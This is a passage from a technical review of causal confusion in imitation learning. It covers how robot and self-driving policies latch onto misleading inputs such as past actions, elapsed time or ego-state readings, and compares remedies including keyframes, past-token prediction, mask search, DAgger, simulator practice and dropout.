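If the answers are no, yes, yes, no, yes, the system keeps the second and fifth images. It skips the third because that image belongs to the same event as the second. Each answer takes three to five seconds, so during training the policy sees a keyframe only after a three-second delay.

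To test whether keyframes help with coverage, Mark and colleagues measured how accurately the task state could be predicted from each policy's memory. Accuracy dropped sharply from demonstrations to rollouts with plain history and with past-token prediction, but not with keyframes.

The method depends on a person who knows which events matter and writes a good question about them. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes pressed the button too early because the model had counted an empty-handed drop as a real one. This happened partly because the correct answer to the question was yes if the gripper was open above the bowl and had been closed before, which is also true of an empty gripper. The delay also caused failures in mug trials where the robot had to decide soon after a grasp. When the researchers supplied a correct keyframe, success on the mug task was 70%, compared with 60% when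 the model chose the keyframe.

*Workspace Models* removes the delay by using vision-language models only during training, to mark the important parts of past images. A small network learns to produce a compact memory from which those parts can be reconstructed. In the paper's tests, this learned memory outperformed BPP-style keyframe selection. A person must still specify what is worth remembering.

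### Predicting past actions

Past-token prediction takes a different approach and starts from a surprising measurement. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied Wen and colleagues' test for copying to newer policies, this time predicting each action from only the previous one. They divided the prediction error for the demonstrator's actions by the error for the policy's actions, so a ratio above 1 suggests copying.

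Policies trained by ordinary regression had ratios above 1, as expected. Diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, meaning their successive actions were roughly 10 to 100 times less connected than a demonstrator's. Torne, Tang and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. But the low ratios alone aren't enough to establish this. A diffusion policy starts each decision from fresh random noise, so it may switch between equally good ways of doing a task, which would also make its actions hard to predict from one another.

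Their remedy is to make the policy predict the actions it has already taken along with the ones to come. From the observations of the last $k$ steps, it outputs

$$\hat{a}_{t-k},\, \dots,\, \hat{a}_{t-1},\, \hat{a}_t,\, \dots,\, \hat{a}_{t+h}$$

The robot carries out only the actions from $\hat{a}_t$ onwards. Predicting the earlier ones during training requires the network to preserve information about what the robot was doing. During use, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and pick the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot really did. Using five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% on three difficult simulated tasks.

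On four real tasks, including counting scoops and replacing a roll of tape, policies trained this way succeeded in 70% of trials on average. Policies without history averaged 15%, and policies with history but without the extra objective almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

Past-token prediction is nearly the opposite of the method of Wen and colleagues, who trained a network to discard excess information about its previous action. Both can help, because the previous action is sometimes a misleading shortcut and sometimes the best record of what the robot has been doing. Mark and colleagues suggest that past-token prediction works when past actions reveal the state of the task. To reconstruct its movements in the mug task, a network needs a record of which mug it has already moved, and success rose from 5% to 40% with past-token prediction. In the drawer search, the arm pulls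 back in the same way whether it has found a drawer empty or failed to grasp the keys, so past actions can't distinguish the two, and success stayed at zero.

It is also unclear how much of the original improvement came from predicting the past. To save memory, Torne, Tang and colleagues first trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories, then froze it while the rest learned from long ones. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested freezing and past-action prediction separately. They found that freezing contributed to success, either alone or combined with past-action prediction, though not on every task. Many of their policies predicted all their past actions and still got worse with longer histories. Mark and colleagues found instead that freezing lowered the share of correct password digits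 from 55.5% to 43.5%. Their frozen part had learned only from current images, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why longer action chunks help

All four policies on the two-armed robot predicted chunks of 50 actions, which is one second of movement. As the earlier example of a 25-step chunk showed, copying predicts a whole chunk less well than a single step. If an action has two possible values and flips every $T$ steps, a policy that repeats the last action is wrong about the $j$-th step ahead with probability $j/T$. Over a chunk of $n$ steps, its average error rate is

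$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{j}{T} = \frac{n+1}{2T}$$

If the action flips every 500 steps, copying the previous action is wrong on 0.2% of next steps but on about 5% of the steps in a 50-step chunk. Predicting when the next flip is due therefore improves accuracy very little when the policy outputs one step at a time and much more when it outputs chunks, so training on chunks more strongly favors learning the timing of the flips.

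Mark and colleagues tested this on the password task by training plain-history policies with chunks of 10 and 50 steps. They then trained a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed from each policy's internal features. The classifier worked well for both policies on held-out demonstrations, but in rollouts its error grew 7.2-fold for the policy with short chunks and 2.9-fold for the one with long chunks. Short chunks also substantially lowered task performance, but they made little difference to a policy that was given the correct count as an input and so did not need history.

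Long chunks could also help because the robot makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a policy on 50-step chunks but let it carry out only the first 10 steps of each before deciding again. It still did much better than the policy trained on 10-step chunks, so at least part of the benefit comes from what the network learns.

Chunking only partly solves the problem. Even with long chunks, the classifier's error nearly tripled in rollouts, and the plain-history robot averaged 12.8%.

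### When plain history works

In simulation, Mark and colleagues found that a policy given plain history did much better than earlier papers had led them to expect, but still much worse than one given the true state of the task. They suspect that real recordings contain more misleading details than simulated ones, such as changing backgrounds and sensor noise.

Agarwal and colleagues go further and argue that plain history has an undeservedly bad reputation. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with different history lengths, network designs and amounts of data, and found that the design mattered a great deal. One common design, a diffusion transformer that Torne, Tang and colleagues had also used, often failed with long histories. A second common design joins all past observations into one long list of numbers. A third keeps each time step separate and lets the network select among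 them, and it worked best when demonstrations were scarce. A real robot using this third design, trained on 100 demonstrations and given 92 past frames, had a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task. The BPP experiments used a different robot and surroundings, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

They also found that long histories did not always make policies forget. In one simulated task, a block starts on the left or the right, and the robot has to push it to the centre, move away, and push it back to where it came from. With only 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories often failed at the pushing itself, but those that managed it usually returned the block to the correct side. In the password task, the policy lost count, perhaps because tracking seven button presses is harder than remembering one of two sides. Like the real robot's missed grasps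 in the BPP experiments, the pushing failures show that a longer memory can damage skills that don't need any memory.

In another task, where the robot fits a square nut onto a peg, longer histories lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the success rate. De Haan and colleagues reported the same reversal in Pong, though the nut result comes from a single training run of one network design. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the nut result to covariate shift and found that the penalty for a long history shrank as they added demonstrations.

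Too little memory also causes failures. In a version of the block task where the robot grasps a brick instead of pushing a block, carrying the brick to the centre looks much like carrying it back. Given only four past frames, the robot switched between the two plans, and the resulting jerky movements led to collisions and missed grasps.

### A memory that works like a clock

The clearest evidence of a specific misleading feature comes from Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*. They studied the best-performing policy released with RoboMME, a simulated benchmark for robot memory. The policy is built on π0.5, and its memory holds 32 time-stamped images spaced evenly over the episode so far. In one task, the robot must pick up a cube and place it on a target one to five times, as instructed, and then press a button. In another, it carries a cube back and forth between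 two targets up to three times.

The researchers made the robot stand still for five seconds twice per episode, without changing the scene. Success on the first task fell from 47 to 16 of 50 episodes, and on the second from 44 to 10. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early, as if it had treated the waiting time as time spent on the task.

The robot succeeded in 16 episodes of the first task, all of which required only one repetition, so the first opportunity to press the button was also the right one. It failed in all 34 episodes that required more repetitions.

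To test whether the pauses disturbed the robot physically, Zhang and An repeated them but kept images from the pauses out of memory and stopped the time stamps. Success returned to 45 and 47 out of 50. The robot had stood still just as before, so the earlier failures must have come from what the memory recorded.

A policy would rely on time because demonstrators work at a steady pace and rarely stop. On the first task, a rule that looks only at elapsed time predicts the number of completed repetitions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common number. On recordings of people operating real robots, a rule like this was 92% to 93% accurate when the task had three regular cycles. On more varied real recordings, accuracy was 62% to 75%.

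If the policy relies on the time stamps, changing them alone should change its behaviour, and it did. With no pauses and the same images, multiplying every time stamp by 1.5 cut success from 47 to 18, and every failure was an early press. Halving the time stamps cut success to 24, and most of those failures were extra repetitions. Because only the time stamps changed, these results are much stronger evidence of the cause than a low success rate would be.

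### Why the simple fixes failed

Since the policy misreads its time stamps, the natural fix is to remove them. Another is to include pauses in the training data. Zhang and An trained new policies to test both ideas. The figures are successes out of 50, with and without two five-second pauses:

| Policy | Picking, no pauses | Picking, pauses | Carrying, no pauses | Carrying, pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
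| With time stamps | 41 | 17 | 48 | 10 |
| Without time stamps | 42 | 21 | 47 | 14 |
| With time stamps, retrained on a second computer | 32 | 16 | 46 | 11 |
| Same, with pauses added to most training examples | 24 | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| Same, with fewer and shorter pauses added | 39 | 19 | 48 | 12 |

Without time stamps, the policy was no longer affected by rescaling them, but it still failed after a pause. This is because its memory holds a fixed number of images spaced evenly in time. After 300 steps of work and 200 of waiting, about 12 of the 32 images show the robot doing nothing. When the researchers inserted 12 such images without pausing the robot, success fell from 42 to 24 on the picking task and from 47 to 23 on the carrying task. Filling the same places with copies of images that showed the robot working did little or no harm. The policy apparently treats a stretch of unchanging images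 as a sign of progress, though it isn't clear which property of those images it responds to.

Adding pauses to the training data should have broken the link between time and progress. With many added pauses, pauses no longer affected the policy on the picking task, but only because it had become worse at counting. It still solved every episode that required one repetition but failed most of the others. Zhang and An suggest that the original policy had relied partly on time to count, and that when time stopped being informative, the policy lost that cue without learning to count events instead. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and say that slower learning or a crowded memory may have contributed. With fewer added pauses, the policy kept more of its ability to count but remained just as vulnerable to pauses.

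Changing the rule for what enters memory helped. Zhang and An wrote a detector for stretches in which nothing happened, meaning that the arm returns to an earlier position, the rest of the scene is unchanged, and the robot has neither made nor released contact with anything. The system reduces each stretch to a single image and renumbers the time stamps to match. Without retraining, success under pauses rose from 17 to 34 on the picking task and from 10 to 30 on the carrying task, which recovered about 70% of the loss on the first and about 50% on the second.

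The detector fits the test closely because the researchers designed the interruptions to leave the world unchanged. It also uses exact information from the simulator that a real robot would have to estimate. It sometimes deletes real work, such as when a robot puts a cube down and comes back for it, because the robot has returned to an earlier position. A memory that skips waiting would also be wrong for timed tasks, such as toasting a sandwich for three minutes.

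Other ways of choosing what to remember fit the same explanation. The researchers tested several existing memory designs on the picking task, this time with 15-second pauses. They also tested five-second interruptions in which the robot rolled its wrist back and forth:

| What the memory keeps | No interruption | Pauses | Wrist movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images evenly spaced in time | 47 | 16 | 16 |
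| Parts of images that changed | 39 | 30 | 21 |
| Keyframes from completed sub-goals | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| A text list of sub-goals | 46 | 48 | 47 |

A memory that selects changed pixels leaves out much of a pause but records a moving wrist. The memories based on sub-goals left out both. The keyframe memory has a different weakness, which also appeared in the BPP experiments. When the robot closed its gripper on empty air, success fell from 38 to 27, but this did not affect the text list.

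Results were mixed for two policies from other research groups. Both add something to memory at every step, but five-second pauses cut one policy's successes from 50 to 7 and the other's only from 50 to 47. Storing experience by time evidently makes the clock shortcut possible but not inevitable. All of these experiments were simulated and used scripted interruptions, so they don't show how often a real robot would be misled.

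The results raise a question about methods that train a memory to estimate progress. In *Memory Without Curation*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing in advance what a robot should remember, because keyframes leave out the movements between them and text leaves out physical detail. They instead train a memory to reconstruct past images, actions and body readings, and to predict how far the task has advanced. They report that it raised success on real tasks by 50% over a policy that sees only the present. But they define progress as the current time step divided by the length of the demonstration. At a steady pace, elapsed time predicts that number very well, so this objective could reward the shortcut that Zhang and An found. Inserting a few pauses would be an easy way to check.

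### A log full of failed attempts

A written memory can mislead a robot too. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) built a policy for household jobs lasting up to 15 minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen or fetching everything needed for a recipe. One part of the policy decides on the next step, such as "pick up bowl", and another turns that step into movements with the help of a short video memory. The first part keeps a text record of what the robot has already done.

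The simplest text memory is a list of every instruction so far. In the demonstrations, each instruction usually appears once, because the demonstrator picks up the bowl on the first try. If a robot keeps missing the bowl, its list repeats "pick up bowl" three or four times in a row, a pattern that rarely or never appears in the training data. Policies with this list did much worse than policies that kept a short summary and updated it only when a step succeeded. With the summary, a robot that has missed the bowl three times has the same text memory as one about to try for the first time. Like keyframes, the summary works by making different histories look alike.

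To create training examples of these summaries, the researchers gave a language model the list of steps from each recording, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to keep only what would matter later. So this method also relies on outside knowledge of which events matter.

Sometimes, however, a robot should remember its failures. A robot that has just failed to pick up a chopstick should try a different height, and it can do that only if it remembers the failure. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues collected extra data in which a person took over after a failed attempt and demonstrated the correction. They left the failed attempt in the policy's video memory during training. The policy learned to adjust its grasp after a miss, while a policy without memory, trained on the same corrections, improved much less. The failed attempts helped here because the data showed what to do after one,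 whereas they had confused the policy with the text list because its training data contained hardly any.

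## Can an imitator find the true causes by acting or by asking the expert?

An imitator can find the true causes by acting or by asking the expert, but researchers have shown this mainly in small tasks where each input carries one piece of information. The search often fails when the misleading signal is mixed into useful inputs, such as joint positions. In those cases, training in a simulator can work better because the policy keeps all its inputs and learns from the consequences of relying on them.

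### One network for every possible set of causes

The method of de Haan and colleagues starts with a mask $G$, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each input. A 1 marks the input as a cause of the expert's action, and a 0 marks it as a nuisance. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible masks, so training a separate policy for each soon becomes impossible. De Haan and colleagues train a single network $f_\phi$ that works with any mask:

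$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([\,X \odot G,\; G\,]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs, and $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, setting the supposed nuisances to zero. The network also receives the mask, which distinguishes inputs that are actually zero from those the mask has hidden. At every training step, the algorithm draws a random mask and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs.

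The trained network contains many policies, and which one it follows depends on which inputs are hidden. For example, it brakes for pedestrians if the dashboard light is hidden, but for the light if the pedestrian is hidden. The policy that wrongly relies on the light would score better on held-out recordings, so choosing between them means testing them in other situations.

### Scoring masks by reward

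One test lets the policies act. The algorithm picks a mask, runs the corresponding policy for an episode and records the total reward. Trying every mask this way would take more than a billion episodes with 30 inputs, so de Haan and colleagues assume that each input adds a fixed amount to the reward:

$$R(G) \approx b + w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2 + \dots + w_n G_n$$

With 30 inputs, this leaves 31 numbers to estimate, which the algorithm does by linear regression. It then draws the next mask, including input $i$ with probability

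$$p(G_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_i/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes it favour the promising inputs more strongly. After each episode it updates the weights, and at the end it keeps every input whose weight is positive.

For example, suppose the inputs in MountainCar are position, velocity and the previous action, and the car loses a point for every step it takes, up to 200. Four episodes with invented rewards are enough to estimate the weights:

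| Position | Velocity | Previous action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −170 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −150 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −200 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −140 |

Adding the first three rows gives $3b + (w_1 + w_2 + w_3) = -520$, and the last row gives $b + (w_1 + w_2 + w_3) = -140$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $2b = -380$, so $b = -190$. The weights are then 20 for position, 40 for velocity and −10 for the previous action. The best mask therefore keeps position and velocity and drops the previous action. The algorithm has never tried this mask, but its predicted reward is −130. With $\tau = 10$, the chance of drawing it next has risen from 12.5% to 63%.

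The model gives each input the same weight regardless of which other inputs the policy can see, and this isn't always realistic. For example, the previous action might harm a policy that can see velocity but help one that can't, because the last push is a clue to which way the car is moving. Drawing promising masks more often should reduce this problem, because the true causes are then visible in most of the later episodes.

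### Scoring masks by asking the expert

The other test replaces rewards with expert answers. The algorithm first runs policies with random masks to collect situations, then looks for those where the policies disagree most:

$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\Big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_G(X)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the average of the policies over all masks, and KL measures how far one policy's action probabilities are from that average. The expert labels only the situations with the highest scores.

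Suppose a pedestrian is in the road and the dashboard light is off. If half of the policies give braking a probability of 90% and the other half 10%, the average is 50% and the score is 0.53 bits. If the light is also on, all the policies might give 90%, in which case the score is zero and asking the expert would not help choose between them.

The algorithm next measures how well each mask predicts the expert's answers and fits the same linear model to the results. The published pseudocode fits the weights to the prediction error and then returns the mask with the highest value, which would be the worst mask. The error therefore needs a minus sign.

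This method can need far fewer expert answers than DAgger because it uses them only to choose among policies the network has already learned, while DAgger uses them to train the policy.

### What the search achieved

De Haan and colleagues tested both versions on the tasks to which they had added the previous action. On MountainCar and Hopper, scoring by reward produced a policy that performed nearly as well as one that had never received the previous action. It took tens of episodes and identified the correct causes in both tasks. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. However, the mask search used the task's reward, which GAIL never receives.

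Both versions also did better than dropout, which here meant using the same network with every input visible. Searching for a mask therefore improved performance beyond what training with random masks achieved alone.

Asking the expert closed only part of the gap, but it earned more reward than DAgger while using far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match the reward of a clone trained without the extra input. GAIL, using 1,500 episodes, did better on Hopper than the expert-query version.

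MountainCar has only eight possible masks, so a few dozen episodes could test each one several times. Hopper is better evidence for the linear model because its 14 inputs give 16,384 possible masks.

For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, encouraging each number to represent a separate feature of the scene. This compression lowered performance somewhat even without the printed digit. Scoring by reward removed the harm the digit caused in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Dropout helped only in UpNDown, and GAIL never did better than chance.

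To check what the search had found in Pong, they also randomized the features it had marked as nuisances and turned the result back into images. The digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed the same. With a random mask of the same size, the ball and paddles changed too.

Expert queries didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for earning reward. A policy can agree with the expert on most frames and still miss the ball at the few moments that decide a point.

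### When one input mixes causes and nuisances

A mask can only keep or remove a whole input. To test how much this matters, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, so that each new input mixed position, velocity and the previous action. After 30 episodes of scoring by reward, the policy earned −145, compared with −137 with the original inputs. After 20 expert queries, it earned −165, compared with −140.

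The problem was more serious in a comparison by Wen and colleagues, whose policies received joint positions from two successive moments. No single input there holds the previous action, because a policy infers it from the difference between positions, which also reveals velocity. The table shows average reward on the four tasks where they could run the mask search:

| Policy | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
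|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone with history | 293 | −64 | 592 | 820 |
| Mask search, 100 interactions | 145 | −68 | 474 | 714 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | −52 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | −15 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | −10 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The mask search did no better than plain cloning on any of them, and on Hopper it did clearly worse. Increasing the interactions from 100 to 1,000 raised its Hopper reward only to 224, while Wen and colleagues' method, which uses demonstrations alone, reached 1,086. They attribute the search's poor results to its failure to separate the inputs into independent features. The search could not run on Ant or Humanoid because they have too many inputs.

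The same search did help the simulated robot arms in Chen and colleagues' Causal-ACT, which applies masks to 153,600 image features. But that policy completed only 2% of transfers when it received every feature, compared with 82% with the chosen mask. A random mask of that size leaves about 76,800 features visible, within a few hundred, so the network had never trained with anything close to the full image. With three inputs, one random mask in eight leaves everything visible. In a large network, therefore, the search can't choose to use all the inputs, even if all of them matter.

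### Choosing where the demonstrations start

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, identify nuisances without asking the expert questions or measuring rewards. They randomize the starting state of each demonstration. Later in a demonstration, nearly all variables correlate because they share a past. At the first step there is no past, so a correlation with the starting state is much more informative.

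The method keeps an observed feature if at least one variable in the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to something the expert does in the next few steps, and it masks the rest. In CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, the pole's starting angle affects both the image and the expert's next push, so the method keeps the features that show the pole. Pfrommer and colleagues also added a coloured square that showed the previous action. At the first step, the square's colour was unrelated to where the cart and pole started, so the method masked it.

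Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost surely never masks a feature that the expert uses, though it may still keep a nuisance feature. The proof assumes that causal relationships stay the same over time and that the expert responds within a known number of steps. It also assumes that the expert uses only features that reflect the true state, and that the relevant probabilities vary smoothly.

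In CartPole and in Reacher, where a moving dot revealed the previous action, the masked policies did much better than plain clones and nearly as well as policies for which a person had covered the nuisance by hand. A gap remained in Reacher, probably because the image features were not fully separate.

This method can't use existing recordings unless their starting states were random, and it needs measurements of the true state as well as images. For a driver, random starting states would include dangerous ones. The method also wouldn't remove speed from a driving policy's inputs, because drivers do respond to speed. When an input is both a cause and a shortcut, the policy has to learn how much to rely on it.

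### Does asking the expert remove the shortcut?

DAgger keeps all the inputs and relies on the expert's labels to teach the policy how to use them. Swamy and colleagues argue that learning from the policy's own rollouts is necessary and sufficient to stop it from latching onto its past actions. Their argument assumes that the history eventually reveals any hidden information and that the policy can recover from early mistakes. In their test on a simulated four-legged robot, which received its target speed only at step 200, adding history made behavioral cloning worse but reduced DAgger's errors.

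Lee's drone had a harder task, and DAgger only partly solved it. An expert program, which knew where every tree was, labelled the states the drone reached and took control when a safety check failed. After one round of 201 training missions, the new policy completed 38 of 180 test missions on its own, or 21.1%. On the 60 missions that the original clone also flew, the new policy completed 12 and the clone completed none. But a second round of training lowered the success rate to 12.8%. Four policies, each trained with a third round and an extra measure against copying, had success rates between 11.1% and 15.6%.

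Lee then repeated the input-swapping test. On frames from the expert's flights, the first DAgger policy still copied the last command. When Lee replaced that command with one from another frame, the policy's output came within 0.15 m/s of the expert's action in that other frame, compared with 0.31 m/s for the original clone. Replacing the image or the goal instead changed the output by at most 0.02 m/s.

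The image had more effect on the policy's output in the states the drone reached by itself. Replacing the image changed the output by a median of 0.17 m/s, and by at least 1.41 m/s in a tenth of the frames. The policy's typical error in these states was still about 0.5 m/s, and in almost a quarter of frames it flew more than 45 degrees away from the expert's direction.

The training data may explain both results. It still included all the original demonstrations, where copying is almost perfect, so training did little to discourage copying in those situations. The expert also knew about trees that the camera couldn't see. It headed somewhere the camera couldn't properly see in 3.7% of frames on its own flights, but in 34% of frames in the states the drone reached. A policy can't learn to predict such directions from the current image. Lee trained each policy only once, so some of the differences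 between rounds may be due to chance.

Corrections can still be a better use of an expert's time than more demonstrations. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), an operator watched robot hands work and, when they failed, demonstrated a recovery from a moment just before the failure. Across four tasks, policies trained with these corrections succeeded more often than policies trained on the same total number of episodes, all of them ordinary demonstrations. The comparison did not test for causal confusion, so the corrections may have fixed other kinds of errors.

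### Does practice in a simulator remove it?

Reinforcement learning can provide feedback on the policy's own behaviour without an expert who answers questions. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small driving planner this way on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving. The planner drives a simulated car while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. At each step it earns a reward for staying close to what the human driver did:

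$$r = 0.7\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\delta}{3\kappa}\Big) + 0.3\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|v - v^*|}{4}\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the car's distance from the human's recorded position, $\kappa$ is how far the human moved in the last step, and $v$ and $v^*$ are the two speeds in metres per second. A small added constant prevents division by zero when the human is standing still. The episode ends with a penalty if the car leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the recording.

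The reward is 1 when the planner matches the human perfectly. If the human drives away from a green light and the planner stays put, the speed part of the reward falls to about 0.02 once the human reaches 10 m/s, and the position part shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Missing the moment to start counts as one wrong prediction in behavioral cloning, but here it reduces the reward for as long as the car stays behind.

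Canevaro and colleagues trained planners with and without the ego state and tested them in closed loop, with the other road users again following their recordings:

| Network | Training | Score without ego state | Score with ego state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Behavioral cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Simple network | Behavioral cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Simple network | Reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 |

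The ego state lowered the cloned transformer's score by 6.5 points but raised the reinforcement-learned planner's by 11.6. These planners use different networks, so the fairest comparison is between the cloned and reinforcement-learned versions of the simple network. The cloned version lost only 1.3 points with the ego state, which could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows clearly that reinforcement learning let the planner benefit from the ego state, but gives weaker evidence that the ego state harms a clone. Reinforcement learning also improved the transformer's score, to 82.01, but the paper does not report how that version scored without the ego state.

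Canevaro and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training helps the planner learn a more accurate causal relationship between the car's motion and its own decisions. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it, because nobody swapped the speed readings to see how the planner responded. The planner also needs the car's speed to control steering and acceleration, so the training may just have taught it to use the reading properly.

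The kind of practice matters too. AIRL, a method related to GAIL, learns its reward by trying to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. With the same simple network, it scored 51.74, slightly below cloning. When the other cars reacted to the planner, AIRL scored 58.74, compared with 32.36 for cloning and 86.51 for DriveMLP. AIRL proved unstable at this scale.

Training DriveMLP took 100 million simulation steps and about 4.7 times as much computation as behavior cloning. The planner still sometimes braked late, overshot turns or hit cars beside it, and the researchers have not tested it on real roads.

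### What each method needs

Shao notes that imitation methods which learn from their own behaviour need an expert who can respond, a simulator, or both. The methods here differ in how much they need of each:

| Method | Practice by the learner | Reward | Expert's role after the first demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks scored by reward | Tens of episodes in small tasks | Total for each episode | None |
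| Masks scored by the expert | Enough to collect situations | None | A few well-chosen answers |
| DAgger | Repeated rounds | None | Hundreds to tens of thousands of answers in de Haan and colleagues' tests |
| GAIL | About 1,500 episodes on Hopper | None from the task | None |
| Random starting states | Random actions, to learn the image features | None | None, but the demonstrations must start from chosen states |
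| DriveMLP | 100 million steps | Calculated from recordings | None |

Testing masks by reward in a real car would be unsafe, because half of all random masks would hide pedestrians from the policy. A simulator avoids this danger, but it has to reproduce the misleading signal as well as the road. If the simulated dashboard light did not respond to the policy's own braking, a policy that relied on the light might pass the test and still fail in a real car.

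## Can the shortcut be removed using demonstrations alone?

Training on demonstrations alone can weaken the shortcut, sometimes greatly, but no method reliably removes it. The demonstrations can't show whether a policy should repeat its previous action or respond to the road, so someone has to supply that information, usually by specifying which inputs are likely to mislead the policy.

### Hiding an input some of the time

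The simplest remedy is to hide the suspect input in a random share of the training examples, a technique called dropout. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used it for a planner at Waymo, a self-driving company. The planner learned from about 60 days of human driving. It received overhead drawings of the road, the traffic lights and other road users, along with a trail of points showing the car's positions over the last eight seconds.

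The researchers expected the network to extrapolate this trail of the car's past positions. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail showed the car already slowing down, and then it would never stop when driving by itself. They therefore erased the trail in half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position.

In simulation, a cloned planner with this dropout handled stop signs, red lights and lane following well. But in many tests it hit a parked car or got stuck behind it, and it never recovered when started off course. Dropout doesn't teach a policy how to recover, so Bansal and colleagues altered some recordings by moving the car up to half a metre and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then adding a smooth path back. They also penalized collisions and leaving the road. The final planner recovered in all 20 off-course tests and hit the parked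 car in 10% of the parked-car tests.

The final planner also responded to the right causes. It behaved correctly in 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. But every planner in the study used history dropout, so the results don't show how much the dropout contributed.

### Why dropout can leave the shortcut in place

If $z$ is the suspect input, $o$ is everything else and $p$ is the dropout rate, training minimizes

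$$(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi(o,z),\,a)\big] \;+\; p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi(o,\text{hidden}),\,a)\big]$$

A flexible network that can detect when $z$ is hidden can minimize the two terms separately. It then contains two policies, one that copies when $z$ is visible and one that responds to the road when $z$ is hidden. Because $z$ is always visible in a rollout, the copying policy controls the car.

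Whether this happens depends partly on what a hidden input looks like. In the 100-step brake-light recording, the driver is braking only 19% of the time when the faulty detector reports a pedestrian and the light is off. Suppose training hides the light in half the examples. If the network receives a separate signal for "hidden", that 19% stays the same, and the policy still never brakes while the light is off. If a hidden light looks the same as a light that is off, the network has to treat the two cases alike. The driver is braking in about 72% of the combined cases, so the best prediction becomes "brake".

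ChauffeurNet's erased trail looks like the trail of a car that has stood still for eight seconds. This resemblance may have made the planner less likely to stay stopped. Dropout also trains the visual part of a network without the easy input, which should help when that part is merely undertrained, as in Lu and colleagues' robot arms.

### Dropping parts of the ego state

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, applied dropout to the ego state in PlanTF, the planner that Li, Mao and colleagues later updated. They first varied what the planner knew about its own car, then tested it on nuPlan in 15-second closed-loop runs. Other road users followed their recordings. The hard scenes were those in which a strong rule-based planner had done worst. Higher scores are better:

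| Information about the planner's own car | Open loop, ordinary scenes | Closed loop, ordinary scenes | Closed loop, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 51.98 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 68.44 |
| Position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering | 88.55 | 83.19 | 67.57 |
| Same, with dropout | 87.07 | 86.48 | 72.68 |

The planner with recent motion had the best open-loop score and by far the worst closed-loop scores. Dropout improved the closed-loop scores of the planner with speed, acceleration and steering by 3 to 5 points.

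Leaving those three readings out worked almost as well as dropout in ordinary scenes. When the other cars reacted to the planner, dropout scored slightly higher in ordinary scenes (80.59 against 79.38) and slightly lower in hard ones (61.70 against 63.14). The clearest benefit of dropout is that the planner keeps most of its open-loop accuracy without driving worse.

Cheng and colleagues hid each of the three readings in 75% of training examples. In ordinary scenes with recorded traffic, dropout rates of 25% and 50% gave closed-loop scores of 81.70 and 83.71, about the same as no dropout. The two-policy problem may explain why such a high rate was necessary. If training hides each reading independently, all three are visible together in 42% of examples at a 25% rate, 12.5% at a 50% rate and 1.6% at a 75% rate. At 75%, the network has little opportunity to learn a separate rule for when all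 three are visible, as they always are when it drives.

The researchers also changed the steering reading in one left turn from 0.15 to 0.5 radians. The planner without dropout then planned a path off the road. With dropout, the planned path was less sensitive to such changes.

### When another input gives the same information

Completely withholding an input avoids the two-policy problem, but the policy may recover the same information from other inputs. For example, the version of Lee's drone policy, described earlier, that was trained without its last command still had a median error of only 0.04 m/s on held-out recordings, but it completed none of its missions. When Lee replaced its measured velocity with the velocity from another frame, its output changed by a median of 1.17 m/s and came within 0.21 m/s of the expert's action in that other frame. The same replacement had changed the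 original policy's output by only 0.31 m/s.

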